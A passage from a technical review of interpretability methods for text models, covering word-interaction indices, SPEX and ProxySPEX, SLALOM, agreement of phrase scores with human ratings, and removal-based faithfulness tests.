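The Shapley interaction index does for pairs what the Shapley value does for words. It computes the second difference for a pair with many different selections of the other words present, and takes a weighted average. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, set out a general family of such averages, which differ only in their weights. For a set S of any size, the Shapley version comes to

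index of S = Σ c_T / (number of words in T − number of words in S + 1)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains all of S. In "not only good", the index for "not" and "good" is −3 + 3/2 = −1.5, midway between CD's −3 and removal's 0.

The pairs "not" and "only", and "only" and "good", also get 1.5 each from the three-word term, so the three pairs together get 4.5 from a term worth 3. The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues avoids this overcount. When computed for interactions of up to two words, it divides the three-word term equally among the three pairs, so "not" and "good" get −3 + 1 = −2. Neither index can show that three words acted together if it is computed only for pairs.

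As with Shapley values, an exact calculation requires every subset of the words, and even sampling is slow. *Explaining Explanations* estimated that scoring all pairs of 500 features for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network would take 1,000 hours, with 200 samples per pair. Integrated Hessians were slower than other methods for a few features but faster for hundreds, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

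### Finding the groups: Archipelago and HEDGE

Someone who reads a review rarely knows in advance which words to test together. Archipelago, which *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) introduced, has one part that finds groups and another that scores them. The scoring part, ArchAttribute, keeps the group and puts the baseline everywhere else:

score of S = f(S from the text, baseline elsewhere) − f(baseline)

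This is the sum of all terms wholly inside S, so ArchAttribute uses two runs of the model to obtain what CD aims to extract from its internals. It works with any architecture, but the model has to process a text that is mostly baseline, which causes the same problems as in removal. In the paper's example, "not very bad", ArchAttribute scores "very bad" as if "not" were absent, which the paper calls an island effect.

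The score measures a group's total effect, so finding the interaction between its words still requires subtracting their individual effects. For "not good", the total is −1 and the individual effects are 0 and 2, so the interaction is −1 − 0 − 2 = −3.

The detection part, ArchDetect, approximates the interactions between features in more than one context and combines the results. The group scores add up to the model's output only if no term involves features from different groups. If ArchDetect failed to link "not" and "good", they would score 0 and 2, which add up to 2, although the model's output for the text is −1.

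The 2021 survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* reports that Archipelago produces explanations faster than the other interaction methods it covers. It also checks the methods against six axioms, including completeness and implementation invariance. Contextual decomposition satisfies none of them, and Integrated Hessians satisfies five.

HEDGE, from *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), builds a tree of phrases from the top down. (ACD, the method of Singh and colleagues, builds one from the bottom up.) HEDGE starts with the whole text as one span and repeats two steps:

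1. For every span, find the point where the words on the left interact least with those on the right.
2. Choose the span whose weakest point is the weakest of all, cut it there and score the two new spans.

HEDGE stops splitting the text when every span is a single word. It measures the strength of an interaction with the Shapley interaction index, applied to spans instead of words. In "not good acting", where "acting" is neutral, cutting after "not" would separate words with an interaction of −3, while cutting before "acting" would separate words that don't interact. If the sign of the interaction is ignored, HEDGE cuts before "acting" and keeps "not good" together.

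The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reproduces an example in which an LSTM misclassified a review containing "never fails". HEDGE's tree showed that the LSTM had missed the interaction between the two words, but ACD's tree did not show this. *PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for considering only neighbouring spans, which makes it overlook interactions between words that are far apart. Such interactions matter when a model compares a claim with its evidence or combines facts from several documents.

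### A thousand inputs: SPEX

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and more than 8 trillion sets of five, so a method cannot feasibly test them all one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few sets matter and choosing masks that let a program identify those sets.

SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients instead of the terms c_T, because computing c_T directly means subtracting so many outputs that their small errors add up. The Fourier coefficient for a set T is the average output over every masked version of the text, with the sign of an output flipped if an odd number of T's words are present. For "not" and "good", this is (0 − 0 − 2 − 1)/4 = −0.75. A simple formula converts Fourier coefficients back into terms. Here it multiplies by 4, which gives −3.

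Computing one coefficient from this definition would take 2ⁿ runs, so SPEX proceeds as follows:

1. Build a structured group of 2ᵇ masks from random patterns. With so few masks, many coefficients become indistinguishable and collapse into 2ᵇ sums. If large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
2. Repeat the group with certain words flipped from present to masked and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if the flips involve an odd number of the words in its set.
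3. Read off the set from its pattern of sign changes. The flips follow a BCH code, which engineers designed to correct errors in digital messages, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and repeat.

Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 words, but with the code, 56 are enough if the set has at most five words. SPEX uses three groups of 256 masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs on texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 inputs. With 16 masks per group, it takes 2,688 runs. The count grows slowly with length, so even a 12-word text takes 21,504 runs at the full setting, although it has only 4,096 possible masked versions.

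Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier, and on two question sets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The question sets were HotpotQA and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting. They used R² to measure how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which uses one weight per input, and with Faith-Banzhaf, which finds the best fit using every possible interaction up to a chosen size.

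| Inputs | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 1.00 (sets of up to 4) | 0.83 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 (pairs) | 0.67 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 (pairs) | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | not feasible | 0.46 |

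For the longest reviews, SPEX needed about 82 coefficients on average, fewer than one for every ten words. Its advantage over LIME shrank from 0.26 for medium-length reviews to 0.12. Random masks hide about half of the words, so a good R² shows that an explanation describes the model's behaviour on such masked texts. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when one phrase is removed from an otherwise intact review.

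In one of two case studies, a HotpotQA question came with 128 sentences, and the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked.

The other was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. Llama was right only 11.8 per cent of the time, but a different part of the text seemed to mislead it. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched yet. When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence,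 Llama's accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, consistent with those scores.

Sanchez and Yu rate SPEX "partial" on three of their five tiers and "unaddressed" on the other two, which cover whether its results mean the same thing to everyone involved and whether new experiments have confirmed its predictions. They object that complex interactions between words are hard for researchers to interpret, and that the HotpotQA annotators marked relevant sentences, not interactions. An explanation could therefore match the annotations without correctly identifying which sentences the model combined. Yu also co-authored SPEX.

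### ProxySPEX and its successors

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity, which is that when a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets with one of those inputs left out tend to have large coefficients too. For the largest coefficients in 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, this was true of more than 80 per cent of the smaller sets.

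This condition is weaker than it sounds. In the negation model, "not" has no effect on its own, so its term is 0. But its Fourier coefficient is 0.75, equal in size to the pair's and opposite in sign, because a Fourier coefficient averages over texts with and without "good".

Decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies, since each branch adds a condition to those above it. ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, runs the language model on each masked version and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

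Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. Total time fell by less, to about a third with DistilBERT and a fifth with CLIP (a larger model that matches images with captions), because training the trees also takes time. With few runs, SPEX often did no better than a linear fit, whereas ProxySPEX did better and kept improving where the linear fit levelled off. However, the trees did poorly on artificial functions made only of five-way interactions, with no smaller interactions to build on.

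ProxySPEX's coefficients also describe the trees rather than the language model. Thies and colleagues try to correct this in ProxySHAP, which trains trees in the same way, uses the same runs to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors, and adds the two results. ProxySHAP also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster and can handle more than 1,000 inputs. On 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier method, KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude.

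The correction is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, which excludes most texts if the inputs are words. For longer texts, ProxySHAP normally relies on the trees alone. More than half of the datasets were tables, where the model under study was often itself a set of boosted trees. However, the advantage also held for language and image models.

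All three methods depend on interactions being sparse, and other recent work supports that assumption. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's outputs on every masked version of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions were close to zero.

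### Can a transformer treat words separately at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that interactions are built into transformers. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and outputs a constant plus the sum of the weights. They prove that a transformer cannot compute such a model except when the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

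The proof uses texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". An attention head's weights add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Here those vectors are identical, so their average is the same however many there are. Every later step therefore receives the same numbers, and the vectors stay identical to one another in every layer, so a model with any number of layers gives the same output for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model would have to add the weight of "perfect" for every occurrence.

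Leemann and colleagues assume that the transformer has no positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position. With these embeddings, the repeated tokens are no longer identical. They concede that such a model could in theory detect the length of a text, but argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts.

BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, which weakens the argument in the same way. If a head attends equally to all tokens, one "perfect" gets half of the attention, two get two thirds and three get three quarters. The output can therefore change with length, though by less with each added word. A later layer could in principle recover the sum by dividing the average by the special token's share of the attention.

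Experiments by Leemann and colleagues suggest that trained transformers don't learn an additive rule. The researchers generated texts from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, so that an additive model was exactly right, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them with positional embeddings. When they repeated "perfect" more often, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simple two-layer networks without attention learned the additive rule well.

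Their remedy, called SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

output = Σ αᵢ × v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and "the" a value of 0. If the two words are equally important, the output for "the good" is 1. If the importance weight, exp(s), is nine times as large for "good", the output is 1.8. In one real review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

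When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the outputs of transformers better than methods that give each token a single score, with up to 70 per cent less error than the closest competitor. On a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, SLALOM's best version tied with SHAP at 0.032 (lower is better), while LIME had 0.094 and IG 0.502. SLALOM took about a fifth as long to compute as SHAP with the same number of samples.

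However, SLALOM's formula can only describe how words dilute one another, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages. It fits two synonyms perfectly, since two values of 1 average to 1 whatever their importance. But if "not" and "bad" are both negative on their own, no choice of importances can make "not bad" positive. SLALOM therefore misses reversals, the interaction that most work on phrases was meant to find.

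The proof is also narrower than its title suggests. It shows that no single set of weights can predict a transformer's output exactly for texts of every length, but it doesn't rule out additive behaviour among texts of equal length, where an average is a sum divided by a constant. Replacing words with mask tokens keeps the length the same, so the proof doesn't apply to removal scores computed that way.

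Word-level scores still have meaning despite the proof, since IG and Shapley values divide up one output for any model, additive or not. But the proof gives reason to doubt that deleting a word will lower the output by its score, or that deleting several words will lower it by the sum of their scores. The size of the error depends on the text. In tests by Kang and colleagues, LIME's single-word weights accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in a transformer's output on the shortest reviews and 59 per cent on the longest.

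## Do phrase scores agree with human judgements of the phrases?

Researchers can calculate the correct score for every phrase in a toy model but not in a trained network, so they have often used human judgements as the reference instead. If people find a phrase positive and the model classifies reviews well, the phrase's score should usually be positive too.

### Why the sentiment treebank became the test bed

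Most sentiment datasets have one label per review, so they can't be used to check the score of a phrase. For the sentiment treebank, Socher and colleagues had people rate every phrase in the parse tree of each sentence. "Not very good" has five such phrases: the three words, "very good" and the whole. A researcher can check whether a method's score falls from "very good" to "not very good", as the human rating should.

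The raters saw phrases picked at random from the whole collection, without the sentences they came from. Each label therefore records what a phrase means by itself, which favours methods designed to score a phrase by itself. In the negation model, contextual decomposition (CD) gives "good" a score of 2 and leave-one-out gives it −1. Anyone who sees only the word "good" will call it positive, so the leave-one-out score disagrees with the human label even though it correctly measures the effect of deleting the word.

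### The first tests of contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative, one for the treebank (87.2 per cent accurate) and one for Yelp reviews (95.4 per cent). They compared CD with leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam that divides an LSTM's output among the words. For the last three, they scored a phrase by adding up the scores of its words.

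The researchers had trouble applying IG. After long experimentation and advice from its inventors, they used a string of full stops as the baseline and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation. They also dropped about 6 per cent of the Yelp samples because numerical problems had made the scores unusable.

The division affects comparisons between reviews, but doesn't change the signs or order of the scores within a review. If one review has word scores of 0.1 and −0.1 and another has 2 and −2, both end up with 1 and −1. The tests below pool words or phrases from many reviews, so IG's results depend partly on the division.

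The first test measured correlations between words' scores and their weights in a logistic regression model, a simple classifier whose weights are easy to interpret. The table gives these correlations and the results of a phrase test.

| Method | Words, treebank | Words, Yelp | Separation of phrases, treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
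| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD's word scores had the highest correlation with the logistic regression coefficients on the treebank, and cell decomposition's had the highest on Yelp. The treebank regression ignores word order and was 83.2 per cent accurate, four points below the LSTM. The LSTM presumably gains those points by handling some words differently in different contexts. A perfect correlation would not be a good sign, because it would hide these differences.

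For the phrase test, Murdoch and colleagues looked for reviews containing a phrase that has the opposite label to the whole review and makes up between one third and two thirds of its length. The praise for Robin Tunney before the "but" is an example. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how well each method's scores separate the positive phrases from the negative ones. The statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-off scores, between the share of negative phrases that fall below the cut-off and the share of positive phrases that do. CD's 0.74 would result, for example, if 87 per cent of the negative phrases and 13 per cent of the positive ones fell below the cut-off that gives the largest difference.

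IG gave negative scores to 87 per cent of the positive phrases. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because a phrase's IG score includes part of its interaction with the rest of the text, so praise that a later "but" cancels can get a negative score. Cell decomposition scored 0 because it tended to give the negative phrases higher scores than the positive ones.

Gradient times input came last on words but second on phrases, so success with words is a poor guide to success with phrases.

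A similar test used shorter phrases from Yelp, up to five words long, that contain a part with the opposite sentiment, such as "used to be my favorite". The sentiment labels came from a logistic regression on word sequences, not from human raters. Only CD clearly separated the positive parts from the negative ones. The other methods tended to score "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. This counts as an error in the test, although a negative score may be correct for leave-one-out.

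For the last test, on negation, Murdoch and colleagues searched the treebank's training sentences for short phrases in which a word such as "not", "lacks" or "never" comes before something positive or negative. They computed the interaction in each phrase by subtraction. With CD, the interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both groups lay near the extremes of all the interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. The test can't be applied to the additive methods, because their subtraction always gives zero. This is better evidence for CD than the word correlations, because a method can't pass the test just by scoring individual words sensibly.

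### A different ranking in 2020

Jin and colleagues scored the phrases in each of the treebank's parse trees and calculated the correlation between these scores and the average human ratings. Their LSTM was 82 per cent accurate and their BERT classifier 92 per cent.

The comparison included their own methods, SOC and SCD, which average over sampled contexts, and GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with SHAP and scores a phrase by adding up its words' scores. In the table, "ACD" refers to the decomposition rules of Singh and colleagues, and "phrase alone" is the model's output given only the phrase.

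| Method | Phrase correlation, BERT | Phrase correlation, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Phrase alone | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Removal | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 |

An additive gradient method beat both CD and ACD on phrases in both networks. On BERT, only SOC was clearly better than GradSHAP. On the LSTM, the top four methods were within 0.03 of one another. The simplest, which runs the model on the phrase alone, was only 0.007 behind the best. Its strong result makes sense, since the raters also saw the phrase alone.

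When Jin and colleagues averaged each phrase's scores over all its occurrences, CD's correlation on BERT rose from 0.307 to 0.376, the largest gain of any method. This fits their objection that the surrounding text affects CD's scores, although CD still ranked last after averaging.

The ranking also depends on the task. On TACRED, a dataset for identifying the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence, the correlation between BERT's word scores and the weights of a linear model was 0.798 for SOC, 0.765 for removal, 0.297 for GradSHAP and 0.005 for CD. On the treebank's words, removal had a much lower correlation than GradSHAP (0.223 against 0.507).

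### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of phrases. Murdoch and colleagues picked phrases that conflict with the rest of the review, whereas Jin and colleagues included all kinds. Adding up the word scores works well for a phrase such as "a wonderful movie". If most phrases are like this, an additive method can get every reversal wrong and still correlate highly with human judgements.

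The networks may also have been trained differently. In their released code, INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), Jin and colleagues train the LSTM only on whole sentences and tell users to remove the shorter phrases from BERT's training data before evaluating explanations. Otherwise the model would learn from the same labels that are later used to evaluate its explanations.

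Murdoch and colleagues don't say whether they took this precaution. Their LSTM was five points more accurate, and the released code contains a function with Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice that builds its vocabulary with the phrases included. Both facts are consistent with training on phrases as well. CD should find more sensible phrase values in an LSTM that has learned to classify phrases by themselves, but this explanation is a guess.

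The gradient methods also differed. GradSHAP is related to IG, but it is not the version with full stops and rescaled scores that did badly in 2018. A faulty copy of CD is a less likely explanation, at least for the LSTM, because INK Lab started from Murdoch's own file. The change of architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since GradSHAP also beat CD on the LSTM.

In both studies, the researchers' own methods ranked first in the phrase tests. Neither group ran the other's phrase test on its own networks, which would have been the easiest way to find out how much the choice of phrases affects the results.

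### A score can match the label and misdescribe the model

Phrase scores can agree with human judgements without explaining anything about the model. A program that ignored the model and looked up each phrase's rating in the treebank would produce scores with a correlation of 1 with human judgement for every model, including one with random weights. That correlation is higher than that of any method in the table.

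Attribution methods don't have access to the phrase ratings, so their agreement with people must come mainly from the network. A correlation of 0.66 is therefore reasonable evidence that SOC's scores reflect some of what BERT has learned, but much weaker evidence that any particular score is right. The phrases that matter most to a developer are often ones the model misunderstands, and faithful scores for these phrases lower the correlation.

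The LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained on isolated words with reversed labels shows how this can happen. The phrase-alone method's phrase correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.09 on this LSTM. The method was as accurate as before, since it still gave exactly what the LSTM outputs for each phrase, but those outputs had changed for short fragments. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55, which makes them better for learning how the LSTM treats phrases in normal sentences, but they would hide the fault from someone who plans to use the LSTM on single words.

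### Which explanations do people trust?

Another approach is to show people the explanations and ask them to make a decision. Singh and colleagues did this with eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. The explanations came from ACD, CD, IG and removal, for models that classify film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

In the first task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models. The researchers made the worse model by shuffling some of the better one's weights, which reduced accuracy on film reviews from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent. Each question showed one text that only the better model had classified correctly and one that only the worse model had, so the students couldn't identify the better model by counting correct answers.

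On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over IG and removal was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. The study therefore supports the decomposition scores more than the tree that ACD builds from them. Eleven students answered three questions per method, so each result for film reviews is based on 33 answers.

In the second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD came first on film reviews by a significant margin. However, the students saw only correct predictions, so an explanation that makes people trust every prediction, right or wrong, would do just as well.

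Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by trust. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP, with the stronger evidence against GradSHAP. If trust followed agreement with the phrase labels, we would expect stronger evidence against ACD, which had a correlation of only 0.370 compared with 0.599 for GradSHAP. For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked well above CD and the phrase-alone method. In one sentence, SCD picked out "a sister" and the person's name next to it as evidence that two people are siblings, while CD missed this pattern.

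These rankings measure plausibility. Singh and colleagues' first task has a correct answer and is more informative, but it doesn't test whether each score is accurate either.

### How readers combine the scores of neighbouring words

Most heat maps give each word its own colour, but readers don't take in words one at a time. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word changes how important people think the next word is. They showed 100 crowd workers coloured sentences from Wikipedia and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was factual. The workers rated the importance to the model of one word in each of 150 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7.

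For 64 of the workers, the colours were random. The researchers fitted the ratings with a statistical model that accounted for each word's own colour, its length and several other properties.

Neighbouring words still affected the ratings. When the word on the left formed a common phrase with the rated word, as "New" does with "York", a stronger colour on the left word tended to raise the rated word's rating. This effect appeared when the rated word had a medium colour. When the neighbour was not part of the same phrase, a stronger colour on it made the rated word seem less important by contrast.

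The other 36 workers saw real SHAP scores. Jacovi and colleagues found both effects again, but this time they came from the word on the right within a phrase. They suspect the difference arises because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the effect exists, but its direction is uncertain.

A reader who sees "New" in a dark colour and "York" in a pale one may therefore form an impression of "New York" that matches neither the word scores nor their sum. Showing a single score for the phrase would avoid this. The colours in the experiment showed only importance, so we can't infer from the results how people combine a positive word with a negative one, as in "not good".

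### Would whole sentences be easier to read?

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared words with whole sentences as the unit of explanation for BERT classifiers. Crowd workers labelled texts with 10 per cent of each text highlighted, either as separate words or as whole sentences. A control group saw no highlighting. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and the other was whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral.

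| Highlighting | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time, Wikipedia (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more effective than words, but their tests don't support this for accuracy. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017, and the p-values for words versus sentences were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia. The clearest result is that highlighting made people worse at judging film reviews, which they can do well without help.

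The study also used SHAP scores for each word or sentence to check whether explanations are stable. For BERT on film reviews, two models that differed only in their random starting weights had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 per cent of reviews, but never exactly the same top quarter of words. The researchers then compared the trained model with one whose classification layers had random weights. A good explanation should differ between these two models. The top sentences had no overlap in 49 per cent of reviews, while the top words had none in 8 per cent.

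Part of this contrast arises because a review has fewer sentences than words. A review with eight sentences has two in its top quarter, so complete agreement and complete disagreement are both common. With 200 words, the top quarter has 50, and both outcomes are very unlikely. Across models and datasets, sentences did better in 8 of 12 comparisons of equivalent models and in 10 of 12 comparisons with a partly random model.

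Sentences are also too large a unit for many questions in this field. For example, a single score for the sentence about Robin Tunney would hide the contrast within it.

### Phrases in newer models

The LSTMs and BERT classifiers in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so the rankings of the methods may not hold for a large language model.

The most direct continuation is contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). In the first version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T reliably finds words and phrases of contrasting sentiment in film reviews and of contrasting topic in news articles. They also report that it was better than SHAP and LIME at helping people pick the more accurate of two models and trust a model's outputs. These experiments closely follow those of 2018, and the same objections apply.

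The research then moved away from phrases. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) evaluates CD-T on how well it finds circuits of attention heads. According to Sanchez and Yu, the work on pathology reports uses CD-T to choose attention heads, then averages their attention to find the influential words. The words a doctor sees therefore have unsigned attention scores, not CD scores.

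Recent work on large language models mostly compares explanations with human judgement through a few examples. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows the words with the top 10 per cent of scores in two film reviews. Its method, Grad-ELLM, highlights all of "very little positive" in a negative review, while other methods tend to highlight "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM's highlight is more sensible, but it consists of three separate word scores. It doesn't show whether the model treats the phrase as a unit, or even whether "positive" counted for or against the prediction.

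*DMDIntel* (2026) compares the top words from several methods with a list of correct words, for language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. For one hateful sentence, its own method placed all five correct words among its top nine in both models. SHAP's lists were shorter and included several of the five. A longer list is more likely to include the correct words, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and neither involves phrases.

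Other studies evaluate sentences instead of phrases. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds up token scores over each sentence to compare methods on three chat models, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also reports its results by sentence. This is practical for long prompts, but it doesn't show whether the scores would be right for a phrase like "not very good". No test on large language models seems to be as thorough as the 2020 treebank comparison, which used human ratings for thousands of phrases.

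Without such a test, one can easily find a plausible explanation for any score. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applies SHAP to phrases in a sentiment classifier and finds a positive score for "neither parker". The paper says this is because the model recognises the phrase as part of a balanced comparison, but a model that ignored "neither" could produce the same score.

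## Do the scores predict how the model behaves?

A score can agree with human judgement and still misdescribe the model, so researchers also test scores against the model itself. Most of these tests check whether removing high-scoring words changes the output a lot, and whether keeping only those words preserves much of it.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Two common tests rank the words of a text by score, then remove the top k words or keep only those:

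comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(top k words alone)

Here f is usually the probability or logit of the class the model predicts for the intact text. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the top words, while low sufficiency is good because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the output. Researchers often average the results over several values of k.

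A deletion curve plots the model's output as words are removed one at a time, highest score first. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words in the same order. With a good ranking, the output falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion, so the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large.

Suppose a review contains "superb", "excellent" and "watchable". The first two are interchangeable, as in the redundancy model, and the third adds 0.2 whatever else is present: f = a + b − ab + 0.2w. The output is 1.2. Leave-one-out gives the words 0, 0 and 0.2, so it ranks "watchable" first. The Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) give them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so they rank "watchable" last.

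| Test | Leave-one-out ranking | Shapley or IG ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out scores better on comprehensiveness at k = 1 and on sufficiency at k = 2, but worse on both when we average over the two values of k. The number of words the test removes can therefore change which method looks more faithful.

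These tests also use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shilpika and colleagues use, also checks the sizes of the scores. In its usual form for word scores, a program removes random sets of words, predicts each change in output by adding up the scores of the removed words, and averages the squared errors. In the example above, the Shapley values predict that removing "superb" will lower the output by 0.5. The output doesn't change, so the squared error is 0.25. Removing both synonyms lowers the output by 1.0, as predicted, so the error is zero.

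### Why removal tests are partly circular

No method can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness at k = 1 if the test replaces words the same way leave-one-out does. The test measures the effect of removing one word, and leave-one-out picks the word with the largest effect. Likewise, for sufficiency at k = 1, no method can beat scoring each word by the model's output on that word alone.

With larger k, neither method is guaranteed to score best, but the result still depends on what replaces the removed words. Pham and colleagues found that plain deletion and input marginalization each did best on the test that used its own way of removing words.

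The tests also have the same out-of-distribution problem as removal methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), a large audit of small models, provides a way to see how large the problem is. It studied "decision models", which read a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer in a single pass. One of its datasets was e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label.

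On that dataset, the best method had a comprehensiveness of 0.664 when the test deleted words and 0.598 when it replaced them with a mask token. A random ranking's score rose from 0.195 to 0.297, and the best method's lead over it shrank from 0.469 to 0.301. The randomly ranked words were no more important in the second test, so the rise must come largely from the mask tokens, which the underlying language model never saw in pretraining.

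Developers can also train an attribution method to do well on the test itself. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this for image classifiers in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a second network to rank the parts of each image. At each training step, they kept a random number of the top-ranked parts, masked the rest, and adjusted the second network to bring the classifier's output closer to its output on the intact image. On average, the resulting rankings scored better than those of existing methods on insertion and deletion curves.

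This approach is sensible if the curves define faithfulness, but if they don't, it shows that a method can score well simply because it suits this way of masking inputs. Møller and colleagues also point out that one ranking can be best at every k only if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. Removal breaks this condition in the three-word review, where the best single word to remove is "watchable" but the best pair is "superb" and "excellent".

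### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this circularity by building a task in which they know what the model has to use. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras et al., 2019) used an arithmetic regression task in which an LSTM read a sequence of numbers and had to output the sum or difference of two of them. For the difference, the scores should rise with the first number and fall with the second.

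The target contains no interaction, so leave-one-out, IG and contextual decomposition should all give the same answer. The task can therefore reveal errors a method makes inside an LSTM, where gates multiply the numbers even though the task is additive. It doesn't test which method best handles phrases like "not good".

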